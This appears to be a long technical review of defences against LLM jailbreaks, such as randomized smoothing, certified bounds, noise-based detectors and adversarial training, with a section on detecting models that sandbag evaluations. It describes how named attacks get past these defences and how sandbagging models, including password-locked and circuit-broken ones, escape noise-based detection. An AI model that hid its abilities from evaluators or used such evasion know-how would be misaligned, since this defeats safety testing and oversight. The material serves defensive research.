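| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

SmoothLLM stopped most of the GCG attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only about half of the PAIR attacks. It also cut the model's accuracy on ordinary instructions by about half. One reason for the lost accuracy is that SmoothLLM returns the model's answer to an altered copy of the prompt, so even a typo-free request reaches the model with random characters in it. Semantic smoothing gives the model readable text and loses little accuracy.

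Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing randomly edits characters or words in copies of a prompt, rewrites the copies as normal text, and takes a vote on whether to accept the prompt. If the prompt passes, the model answers the original version, which avoids most of the damage to ordinary requests. With ten copies, a response took 7.7 seconds instead of 0.7.

Letting PAIR query the defended system raised its success rate on Vicuna by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the defence. The queries give PAIR feedback, but its search strategy isn't designed for any of these defences, so the small rise doesn't show that they would resist an attack designed to defeat them.

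Hase and colleagues also found fluent attacks harder to stop. Against fixed prompts on Vicuna-13B, RESTA's strongest reported setting cut GCG's success rate from 94% to 2%, but PAIR's only from 84% to 30%. SmoothLLM cut them to 7% and 66%. RESTA preserved more of the model's usefulness, scoring 50.3 on a general benchmark, compared with 27.8 for SmoothLLM and 61.5 without a defence. But Hase and colleagues reported results with different kinds and amounts of noise for different attacks. An operator has to choose one setting before knowing which attack it will face, so the combined results are somewhat optimistic.

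### Guarantees with weaker premises

**Attacks that fail only most of the time.** Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attack strings still worked after random edits. Success fell gradually and never reached zero, which contradicts the k-unstable premise. They therefore assume only that a string with at least k changed characters fails with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The bound on α becomes

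α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k edits land in the attack string).

The worked example for Llama 2 sets the acceptable risk at ε = 0.05 and finds the smallest k that meets it. The attack success rate after k random character swaps follows the curve 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which drops below 5% at k = 6. With the earlier 240-character prompt, at least 6 edits land in the adversarial string about 98% of the time, which gives α ≥ 0.93. The paper suggests ten copies for a 95% chance of a safe result, but the formula requires only two, because a tie of one safe vote to one unsafe vote counts as safe.

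The formula overstates the benefit of voting, though, because the curve averages over many attack strings. An average survival rate of 5% could mean that each string survives 5% of edits, or that 5% of strings survive all of them. Voting eliminates the first kind of failure but has no effect on the second. The constant 0.013 in the fitted curve suggests that a few strings survive however many characters change.

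The curve also starts at only about 30% for k = 0, so most of the strings apparently failed before any edits. Dividing the rate after 6 edits by this starting value suggests that about one in seven working attacks survived, rather than one in twenty. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that they tested only 7-billion-parameter models and that the curve may differ for other models and attacks. Their certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random edits.

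**No assumption about where the attack is.** Lin, Niu and colleagues give a bound for any perturb-and-vote method. To keep the probability of a failed vote below η, it is enough that

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/η) / 2N).

This bound doesn't require the attack to be a suffix, or even a separate string, but it assumes that most altered copies lead to a refusal, which is what the defence is supposed to achieve. For η = 5% and ten copies, the bound requires α ≥ 0.89, although 0.70 is enough under the exact formula above. With fewer than six copies, it requires an impossible α above 1, so it gives no guarantee for the two-copy version that the team also tested. That version cut GCG's success on Llama 2 from 49.4% to 1% or less.

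Lin, Niu and colleagues calculate how many edits are needed by assuming that α grows by at least L for each unit of perturbation. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant sets a maximum rate of change, so it can't guarantee that α grows at all. If a fluent attack still makes sense with many typos, α may barely grow, and no amount of editing that leaves the prompt readable would satisfy the condition.

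*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that attacks are fragile. Its system runs the model on copies of the prompt that each keep a random subset of the tokens, then takes a vote. An attacker who replaces some tokens can affect only the copies that include at least one of them. Ordinary models do badly on prompts with missing words, so the team first fine-tunes the model on such prompts, a step it calls noise-augmented alignment. The certificate requires only a large majority among the copies and a limit on how many tokens the attacker replaces, regardless of which ones.

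If the prompt has n tokens and each copy keeps k of them, a copy contains none of the r replaced tokens with probability

ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

In the worst case, all the other copies switch to the wrong label. The winning label loses up to 1 − ρ of the vote and the other label gains as much, so the original margin between them must exceed 2(1 − ρ). Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and algorithm use the weaker condition that the margin exceeds 1 − 2ρ.

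The difference invalidates the main result. In the recommended setting, each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, so any one token appears in 70% of the copies. An attacker who replaces that token could in principle control 70% of the votes, so the correct condition certifies no replacements. Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of about 14.6 tokens. Even their weaker condition allows a radius of at most 7 with the 100,000 copies they used, so the error in the theorem doesn't fully explain the figure. If each copy keeps only 10% of the tokens, the correct condition could certify up to about 6 replacements, but the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from about 68% to 34%.

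The fine-tuning may still help in practice. With it, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, compared with 3.5% for SmoothLLM, though these results come from particular attacks and don't guarantee robustness.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) extends certificates from single prompts to conversations. If the model stays safe with a probability of at least p in every turn, it stays safe for k turns with a probability of at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, this lower bound is 60% after 10 turns and 36% after 20.

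The team tries to slow this decline by bounding clusters of conversations separately and by introducing a second probability, β, that a turn leaves the conversation safe with most of its safety margin intact. The bound βᵏ improves on pᵏ if β is larger than p. But any turn that keeps most of the margin also keeps the conversation safe, so the true worst-case β can't exceed the true worst-case p. The estimates for Llama 2 were 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, and the difference must come from how the team estimated them.

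The resulting bounds are low. For Llama 2, the certified probability of staying safe falls from 36% after 5 turns to 2% after 20, and for GPT-4o it falls from 55% after 5 turns to 32% after 10. The guarantee covers only an attacker who changes up to five characters per turn, while real multi-turn attacks usually lead the conversation towards harm through fluent requests. When Liu and colleagues tested attacks of that kind, Llama 2 stayed safe in 22% of 20-turn conversations, well above the 2% bound, but the bound doesn't cover those attacks. They also estimated the worst-case probabilities from samples, which can miss rare failures that an attacker would search for.

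### An audit with public jailbreak prompts

Semantic attacks violate most of these premises. A role-play scenario has no odd string to delete, it remains readable after a few typos, and a faithful paraphrase preserves it. In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of the defences against such attacks. They ran 100 prompts from public sources, including forums and code repositories, on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 served as the judge, and humans checked some of its labels.

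The audit covered six defences and tested five of them on these single-turn prompts. The table gives attack success rates for four of the models and the mean for all six. The rates for the two omitted models, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6, never exceeded 1%.

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma 4 | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 4% | 0% | 15.2% |
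| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 11% | 4% | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 1.2% | 5% | 11.5% |

No defence helped much on average, and the attack success rate on Phi-4 was 24% without SmoothLLM and 38% with it. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random characters leave the role-play intact but disturb the wording that Phi-4 learned to refuse. Voting can also raise the success rate, because an attack that succeeds on most copies then succeeds overall. But voting over ten unedited copies could raise an expected rate of 24% to at most about 30%. If the rise to 38% is real, the edits must have made individual copies more likely to succeed.

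The averages understate what the defences might do, because four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so they could not improve. On Phi-4 and Granite alone, the mean success rate was 40% undefended, 43.5% with SmoothLLM, 47% with semantic smoothing and about 32% with each of the other three. The prompts had also circulated publicly, so developers may have trained the stronger models to refuse them.

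The statistical evidence for harm is weak. Pratap and colleagues report p ≈ 0.03 for the rise on Phi-4, without correcting for the 30 combinations of model and defence in their results. A standard correction for 30 tests would require a p-value below about 0.002. Their test also assumes that the two runs used different prompts, but both used the same 100. A paired test requires the number of prompts that changed outcome in each direction, which the published totals don't give. The p-value would be about 0.0001 if 14 prompts went from refusal to success and none went the other way, and about 0.08 if as many prompts changed in both directions as the totals allow.

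Self-denoised smoothing produced the clearest effect in the table, an improvement in Granite's rate from 56% to 28%. The difference remained significant after the correction. However, software errors ended 43 of the 600 conversations in that test early, and Pratap and colleagues calculated the rates from the rest.

Some results can't be effects of the defences. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it can't make a model answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse. Yet the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek rose from 0% to 11% when erase-and-check was used. Random variation in the model's answers would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons, so the two runs probably differed in some other way, such as their settings.

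The perplexity filter raises the same problem. Pratap and colleagues report that its perplexity test never fired in 3,000 records, but Phi-4's success rate fell from 24% to 11%. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered 803 of the records and may explain the fall, but it can't explain why Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5%. If differences between runs can change success rates by 5 to 11 points, a change of 14 points in a less stable model is weak evidence that SmoothLLM does harm. Running every condition several times on the same prompts would show how much of the change is noise.

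The erase-and-check figure is also inconsistent with the method's own rule. In 283 of 1,800 records, the filter judged every shortened version of the prompt unsafe. The system should therefore have blocked all 283 prompts, but Pratap and colleagues count 91 of them as successful attacks. If the system had blocked those 91, the mean success rate would have been about 8% instead of 13.2%.

The audit explains the failures by arguing that the harmful content of a semantic attack is its meaning, so any rewrite that keeps the meaning also keeps the attack. This does not always hold, since semantic smoothing cut PAIR's success on Vicuna from 98% to 22%. A fluent attack usually combines a request with a framing that persuades the model to answer, and a summary can keep the request but lose the framing. PAIR also tailors each prompt to one model, which may make the prompt sensitive to wording, whereas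 a prompt that people keep sharing has probably worked in many versions and on many models.

The sixth defence, a monitor that watches whole conversations, was tested differently, against attacks that spread each request over four turns. The mean attack success rate was 42.1%, but there was no run without the monitor, so the figure doesn't show whether it helped. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the other conversations, which is no better than chance. Its developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark but hadn't specified how to add up evidence over turns, so Pratap and colleagues supplied that rule. DeepSeek, which had refused every single-turn prompt, gave harmful answers in 75.7% of these conversations.

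## Using the reaction to noise as a warning sign

A majority vote over altered copies of a prompt hides how much their labels disagree. If a classifier labels 60 of 101 copies harmless and 41 harmful, the vote passes the prompt, although such a close split may be suspicious. Some detectors therefore use the reaction to noise as evidence instead of the majority label. They alter an input or a model's weights and raise an alarm if the output changes by more than a set threshold.

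These detectors depend on abnormal inputs reacting strongly to noise and ordinary ones not doing so. They miss any attacks that are stable under noise and raise false alarms on any ordinary inputs that are unstable.

### Images that change label too easily

An early detector of this kind, from *Feature Squeezing* (2017), runs an image classifier on a picture and on a simplified copy with fewer colour levels or with neighbouring pixels smoothed together. It flags the picture if the two predictions differ too much. For example, cutting 256 brightness levels to 8 makes each step 32 levels wide, so a change of 3 levels in one pixel usually disappears while the object in the picture stays recognizable. Unlike random noise, the simplification is fixed, but the detector also assumes that adversarial changes are fragile.

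*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports detecting the Carlini/Wagner attacks, the best known at the time, with 98.8% accuracy on handwritten digits and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy counts both misses and false alarms. If the CIFAR-10 errors were evenly split between the two, the detector would flag one in eight ordinary photographs, far too many for a live moderation service.

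The original paper claimed success only against attacks that did not take the detector into account, and a later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), repeated this condition. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found that existing attacks could get past the detector at stronger settings, with very little visible distortion.

Margins can explain both the early success and the later failure. Many attacks look for the smallest change that works, which leaves the altered input only just past the decision boundary. The earlier formula for a flat boundary gives the share of noisy copies that change label, for noise of standard deviation σ:

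| Input | Distance to boundary | Noisy copies that change label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clear case | 3σ | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, borderline case | 0.1σ | 46% |
| Attack that stops just past the boundary | 0.1σ | 46% |
| Attack that continues further | 3σ | 0.1% |

A detector that counts changed labels can't distinguish the borderline case from the minimal attack, or the clear case from the stronger attack. The stronger attack needs an extra change of only about 3σ, far shorter than the noise. In content moderation, the borderline cases include innocent questions about poisons and weapons.

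Roth and colleagues proposed a more discriminating test in *The Odds are Odd* (2019). An image network computes a raw score, or logit, f_y(x) for each class y. The test takes the predicted class y and compares it with every other class z by measuring

average over noise η of [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)].

A large positive value means that noise moves the prediction towards z. If someone altered a picture of a cat so that the network labels it a dog, noise may partly undo the alteration and raise the score for "cat" relative to "dog", so the test can also suggest the original label. On CIFAR-10, the standardized values for clean and altered pictures were well separated.

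When a classifier's score is linear, noise raises and lowers it equally, so the average change in score is zero even right beside the decision boundary. A test based on this average therefore depends on curvature, such as that around a small pocket of errors surrounded by correctly classified points. The test is less likely than a count of changed labels to flag ordinary borderline inputs, but an attack can succeed by finding errors outside such pockets.

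*Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) showed that attackers can bypass the test. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), another evaluation with full access to the network exposed the test's flaws by giving a standard attack a custom objective. The evaluators blamed the common misconception that a test built to catch certain adversarial examples will catch all of them. The definition of an adversarial example doesn't require it to be fragile.

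### Prompts that get inconsistent answers

*JailGuard* (2023) applies the idea to language models. It makes altered copies of a text or image input, sends them to the model, and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. It can alter an input in 18 ways, 16 of them random and two that take account of the input's content. The choice of alterations strongly affects which attacks it detects, so the default setting combines several.

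Disagreement is greatest for attacks that work on about half of the altered copies. If an attack works on a fraction p of the copies, the chance that two copies get different outcomes is 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for p = 0.5 but only 18% for p = 0.9 or p = 0.1. An attack that works on every copy produces no disagreement about whether to answer. Neither does an attack that works only in its original form, because every altered copy is refused. A detector therefore has to treat unanimous refusals as a warning too. Harmless requests can also cause disagreement, since a request for a short story may produce a different plot every time, even without any alteration.

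Gradient Cuff avoids differences in content by looking only at refusals. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, define the refusal loss of a prompt as the probability that the model doesn't refuse it, and estimate this as the share f(x) of N sampled answers that contain no stock refusal phrase. Their method has two steps:

1. Block the prompt if f(x) is below one half, which means that the model refused in most of its answers.
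2. Otherwise, add the same small random vector to the embedding of every token, measure f again, and repeat for P random vectors. Block the prompt if the estimated gradient, which measures how steeply f changes, is longer than a threshold.

The gradient estimate is

g(x) = Σ [f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)]/μ · uᵢ, summed over i = 1 to P,

where uᵢ is a random direction and μ sets the size of the noise. The operator chooses the threshold so that the system blocks at most a set share of harmless validation prompts, such as 5%. On Vicuna-7B, the method cut the average success rate of six kinds of attack from 76.7% to 25.7%.

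The step that looks for a steep gradient may mostly detect something simpler. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) used Gradient Cuff with N = 10, P = 10, μ = 0.02 and a threshold of 100. With ten answers, f moves in steps of 0.1. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a length of about 64, so a single extra refusal for one noisy copy adds a vector of length

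(0.1/0.02) × 64 = 320

to the estimate, more than three times the threshold. The model samples its answers at random, so an extra refusal can occur even if the noise has no effect. Dividing the sum by P wouldn't remove the problem. A prompt that the model refuses 30% of the time would still typically score about 200 through sampling alone.

With these settings, the system flags almost any prompt that the model sometimes refuses. This helps catch jailbreaks, which often work only part of the time, but it also flags harmless questions that the model sometimes refuses by mistake. The full procedure takes up to N(P + 1) = 110 answers. Comparing the results with 110 answers to the unaltered prompt would show how much the noise contributes.

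*SelfGrader* (2026) retested two detectors, Gradient Cuff and GradSafe, on Llama-3-8B. GradSafe, which adds no noise, computes how the model's weights would have to change to make it begin its answer with "Sure", and checks those changes for a pattern typical of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates for four of the six attacks and the mean for all six. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts, DrAttack splits a request into less suspicious parts, and ActorAttack spreads a request over several turns.

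| Attack | No defence | Gradient Cuff | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 13.0% | 7.3% | 13.0% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| DrAttack | 10.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| ActorAttack | 22.7% | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| Mean of six | 10.0% | 2.4% | 9.8% |

Gradient Cuff stopped about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so its signal still worked two years later on a newer model. It was weakest against GCG, whose odd strings are supposed to be the most fragile. It also raised the average response time from 0.86 to 39.76 seconds.

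*SelfGrader* also reports the pass guardrail rate, which is the share of attacks that a detector classifies as safe, as defined by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*. The rate was 7.7% for Gradient Cuff and 62.9% for GradSafe. This comparison favours Gradient Cuff, because Gradient Cuff counts the model's own refusals as detections, and Llama-3-8B resisted about 90% of these attacks without a detector.

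GradSafe's results vary widely between models. In *SelfGrader*, it flagged 95% of AutoDAN prompts on Llama-3-8B. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), it flagged 2% of them on a Mistral model, and on a Qwen model it flagged none of the attacks that supplied the beginning of the answer. According to that paper, such attacks make "Sure" a natural way to continue, which removes the resistance that GradSafe measures.

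Ordinary conversations also make detection harder. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) adapted GradSafe to dialogue by applying it to a limited number of turns at a time. The adapted method worked well when the harmless conversations were synthetic but much worse on real ones from WildChat, and thresholds set on the synthetic data didn't transfer to the real data. Successful Crescendo attacks, which move gradually from innocent to harmful requests, were hard to tell apart from harmless conversations. A detector tested on tidy harmless examples can therefore look far better than it would be in use.

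### Noise in a model's weights

The same reasoning can apply to a whole model. A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability in an evaluation. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags on these tests could get weaker safeguards than it should.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues, in *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, proposed adding random noise to the model's weights and measuring its score again. Noise normally makes a model worse. They suggested that deliberate underperformance adds a layer of complexity and may be less stable than the ability it hides. Noise might then disrupt the underperformance first, and the score would rise. Their measure is the improvement ratio

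ξ = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise.

A small project, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, reproduced the main effect of the fuller paper, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. When a prompt told Qwen2.5-1.5B to underperform on school mathematics problems, adding noise restored its performance, but only for some random draws of the noise. *An update on Sandbagging Detection through Model Degradation* reports that adding noise also worked on models fine-tuned to underperform.

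In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (November 2026) tested noise on four larger models they had prompted to underperform. They chose the settings on 400 separate questions and averaged five runs, so picking the luckiest result doesn't inflate the figures. MMLU covers general academic knowledge and ARC covers school science.

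| Model | MMLU, no noise | MMLU, noise | ARC, no noise | ARC, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% | 17.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% | 47.5% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% | 6.5% | 30.3% |

Noise clearly recovered much of Qwen's hidden ability and almost none of GPT-OSS's. Llama's improvement on ARC is harder to interpret. Guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%, so a score of 6.5% means the model could identify many of the correct answers and avoided them. Noise that destroyed both its ability to identify correct answers and its tendency to avoid them would raise the score to about 25%, nearly four times the original, without revealing any ability. The measured 30.3% is only slightly higher than that, and the runs had a standard deviation of 30 points.

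A score so far below chance would make an evaluator suspicious even without added noise. A model that gives plausible wrong answers is harder to detect.

### When the underperformance looks natural

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied this case at the UK AI Security Institute with partners at FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team built five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging. Of the two that were, Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one unless the prompt contained a password, and Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises with tools.

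After the game, when the teams knew which models were sandbagging, they tried noise injection with a more compact form of weight noise. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well. Taylor and colleagues had typically seen ratios of about 2 in models that were only prompted to sandbag. Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on two benchmarks, but its scores often rose under noise even when it was given the password and was no longer hiding its ability.

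The difference between the averages was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but too small to identify individual cases reliably. If the reported spreads of 0.116 and 0.076 are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a sandbagged task has a higher ratio than an ordinary one only about 66% of the time (an AUROC of 0.66).

The ratio also creates false signals. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at every noise level, and an evaluator tests five levels on 100 different questions each. The best of the five scores will average about 56% by chance, which gives a ratio of about 1.1. The ratio can also miss real signals when a model's original score is high. A model that scores 80% can't have a ratio above 1.25, while a weak but honest model has much more room to improve.

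Taylor and colleagues concluded that noise doesn't distinguish sandbagging from benign under-elicitation, in which an honest model has not shown its full ability. Noise can also correct an honest model's mistakes, as it did when looped language models stopped refusing harmless role-plays.

An evaluator who only wants to know a model's best performance doesn't need to know why it improved, but fine-tuning worked better than adding noise for that purpose. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models on the tasks concerned. It also improved some honest models, by 10 percentage points in one case, so as a way to detect sandbagging it had the same weakness as noise.

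Noise also worked poorly on the fine-tuned models in Niyigaba and colleagues' study. They tested two versions of Mistral trained to underperform without a password, and two "circuit-broken" versions whose developers had also trained the internal activations to change when the password was missing. With noise, the password-locked models scored about 16% and the circuit-broken ones about 0%. When the model's answer was started with a phrase promising the correct option, the password-locked models scored 50–57% and the circuit-broken ones 25–61%. These results conflict with the earlier report that noise worked on fine-tuned models, and suggest that the effect depends on how the developer trained the model to underperform.

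*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) examines where the underperformance is located inside models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had made 33 models underperform. In 28 of them, changing the activations along one direction at one layer recovered the hidden ability, with a median recovery of 96%. No such single-layer change worked on circuit-broken models, where the underperformance is spread over many layers.

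A mechanism that one precise edit can undo may still withstand random noise because, by the √d argument, a random change barely moves the activations along any one direction. Disrupting the mechanism might therefore take large noise or a lucky draw, which would fit the finding that only some draws disrupt it. This explanation is tentative because noise in the weights doesn't spread evenly over the activations.

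Adding noise to the activations directly hasn't worked reliably either. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested it on three models trained to keep a secret. Even with the best layer and noise strength found for each model, the noisy answers didn't significantly help an auditor discover the secret. In one experiment in *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, noise was "surprisingly ineffective" at producing better answers for retraining a model.

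A developer could also train a sandbagging model to be stable under noise. If the training made the underperformance as stable as the ability it hides, the model's score would not rise under noise. An objection raised in the discussion of Tice and colleagues' method is that such training can have an innocent purpose, such as running the model on very energy-efficient hardware.

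## Training classifiers on perturbed inputs

Votes and noise tests leave the classifier's weights alone and do extra work on every input. A developer can instead train the classifier on altered examples, so that it still runs only once per input. There are three main ways to choose the alterations:

- Noise training adds a random change to each example, drawn from a fixed distribution.
- Training on known attacks mixes a fixed collection of attack prompts or pictures, correctly labelled, into the training data.
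- Adversarial training searches at every step for the change that most harms the current version of the classifier, and trains on that.

Random noise and collected attacks don't depend on the classifier being trained. Once the classifier handles them, further training on them improves it little, and inputs that cause new mistakes are never added to the data. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for inputs that the current classifier gets wrong, but it can find only those that its search method and perturbation budget allow. Many papers use "adversarial training" for any training on attack examples, so a reader has to check which method a paper used.

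### One step of adversarial training

Let θ be the classifier's weights, s_θ(x) its score for an input x with correct label y, and L a loss that grows as the score gets worse. Adversarial training solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(s_θ(x + δ), y) ]

This objective is the worst-case risk defined earlier, with a smooth loss in place of a count of errors. The inner maximization finds the change δ within the budget r that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

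Take a linear classifier with two features and weights w = (3, 4), which flags an input if its raw score w·x is above zero. A harmful example x = (0.4, 0.2) has a raw score of 2. With a budget of r = 0.3, one training step goes as follows:

1. Find the worst change. It points directly opposite to w, so δ = (−0.18, −0.24). The score falls by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, to 0.5.
2. Compute the loss on the altered example (0.22, −0.04). The usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), rises from 0.13 to 0.47.
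3. Move the weights to reduce that loss. With a learning rate of 1, the step adds 0.38 × (0.22, −0.04), which gives w = (3.08, 3.98).

An ordinary training step on the unaltered example would have raised both weights. The adversarial step lowers the second weight, because an attacker can push the second feature from 0.2 to below zero but can't do that to the first. Over many steps, the classifier comes to rely on features whose sign the permitted changes can't flip.

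There is no simple formula for the worst change to a deep network's input, so developers approximate it by projected gradient descent. They compute how the loss responds to each part of the input, move the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss, shrink the total change if it exceeds the budget, and repeat. With seven repetitions, training takes about eight times as much computation as usual. If the search misses the worst change, the classifier trains on an easier one and may look more robust than it is.

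Training on random noise has much less effect than training on adversarial perturbations of the same length. By the √d argument, noise barely changes the score when the input has many dimensions, so training on it would hardly affect the weights. Noise has to be many times longer than the adversarial budget to have a similar effect.

### What image classifiers gain and lose

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2018) made adversarial training the standard method for images. In its CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary network correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures but only 3.5% of attacked ones. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures and 45.8% of attacked ones. The test attacks were optimized against the finished network with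 full access to its weights, but they were the same kind used in training.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of strong attacks on every network it lists. In 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reported a network with 73.7% accuracy under these attacks and 93.7% on unaltered pictures. An attacker could still overturn about a fifth of its correct labels with changes that people barely notice.

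Training on perturbed inputs lowers clean accuracy partly because it discards useful evidence. In the worked example, the second feature is informative on ordinary inputs, and training lowers its weight only because an attacker could reverse it. Labels can also conflict when a harmful picture and a harmless one are less than 2r apart, because some picture then lies within r of both and the training objective requires it to have both labels. A larger budget creates more such conflicts.

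Madry and colleagues' network lost about 8 percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs. A moderation classifier with the same loss would be unusable if much of it came from false positives. A developer can raise the threshold to avoid them, but this also removes some of the added robustness, so comparisons of robustness before and after training should use the same false positive rate.

The protection also transfers poorly to changes not covered in training. Ford and colleagues' digit network, trained on worst-case changes, did worse than an ordinary network under strong Gaussian noise. A limit of 8 steps per colour value excludes rotating a picture or adding a small bright sticker that changes a few pixels a great deal. Training on several kinds of change can widen the protection, but the developer has to think of them in advance.

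Noise training can fix a specific weakness. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (ICCV 2025) found that many vision-language models became easier to jailbreak when the image contained Gaussian noise, because their safety training had used only clean images. Fine-tuning the models on safety examples with noisy images lowered attack success. To defend against optimized images, the researchers added a diffusion model that turns the attacker's changes into something closer to Gaussian noise, which the fine-tuned model can handle. Because Gaussian noise was part of the training, good results on it are weak evidence of robustness to new attacks, and even weaker evidence of robustness to an attacker who optimizes the image against the diffusion model and the fine-tuned model together.

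### Training in embedding or latent space

The inner maximum is much harder to compute for text. The gradient gives a direction in which to move a token's embedding vector, but the resulting vector usually doesn't match any token. An exact search has to try replacements one by one, and adversarial training would repeat that search for every example at every step.

Many researchers therefore let the attacker in the training loop change the embeddings directly. If e(x) is the sequence of embedding vectors for a text x, the objective becomes

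min over θ of E[ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r of L(s_θ(e(x) + δ), y) ]

where δᵢ is the change to the vector of token i. A few gradient steps now find a damaging change, as they do for images. Latent adversarial training does the same to the activations at a later layer. Cunningham and colleagues mention it among the methods for fine-tuning a language model through its internal values.

The changes found this way usually match no real text. Suppose all token embeddings have length 1 and are roughly perpendicular. Replacing one token then moves its vector by about √2 = 1.41. A budget of r = 0.1 is too small to include any replacement, while a budget of 1.41 includes a vast range of vectors that no attacker could produce by typing, and defending against all of them probably lowers accuracy. Training with a small budget may still help with real text if it makes the classifier's score change less steeply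 in directions that token replacements share.

Perturbing later layers may come closer to changing the meaning of a request. At those layers the model has combined information from many tokens, so a shift in its activations could represent a different framing of the request, which no small edit to the embeddings would produce. Training on these perturbations could therefore help against semantic attacks that nobody has collected yet. But the developer has to choose which layer to perturb, and Gu and colleagues found that the most vulnerable layer can change after such training, which suggests that perturbing one layer isn't enough.

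### Adapters trained on known attacks

Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, added small trainable parts, called adapters, to finished guard models. The main adapter sits just after the embeddings and replaces each embedding x with

x + γΔ(x),

where Δ is a small two-layer network and γ a learned number that starts near zero. At first the guard therefore behaves exactly as before. Training then teaches Δ to cancel the effect of an attack, while further small corrections steer the guard's attention back to the important tokens. The original weights stay fixed. The additions make up less than 0.1% of the model and increase response time by about 2%.

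The team trained on known attacks, a method it calls adversarial fine-tuning. The training data contained 300 original texts and 300 attacked texts. The attacks added suffixes, replaced words and rewrote sentences. The team then tested 12 published attacks, using 100 examples per attack from each of three benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy for Llama Guard 3.

| Benchmark | Original guard, attacked | With adapters, attacked | With adapters, unaltered |
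|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3% | 94% | 92% |
| XSTest | 2% | 92% | 92% |
| AdvBench | 22% | 87% | 92% |

These are large gains from 600 examples, but the test data closely resembled the training data. Both used texts from the same three benchmarks and attacks from the same families. Lv and colleagues do not report keeping the training and test prompts separate, and they did not run any attack optimized against the guard with its adapters. The results therefore show that the adapters can undo familiar kinds of tampering, but not how well they would handle new or adaptive attacks.

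The published training objective also can't be exactly what the team used. It rewards the adapted guard for matching the original guard's output on each example. If both guards receive the same attacked text, the adapted guard does best by leaving its adapters switched off and repeating the original guard's mistake. The target for an attacked text was presumably the original guard's verdict on the text before the attack.

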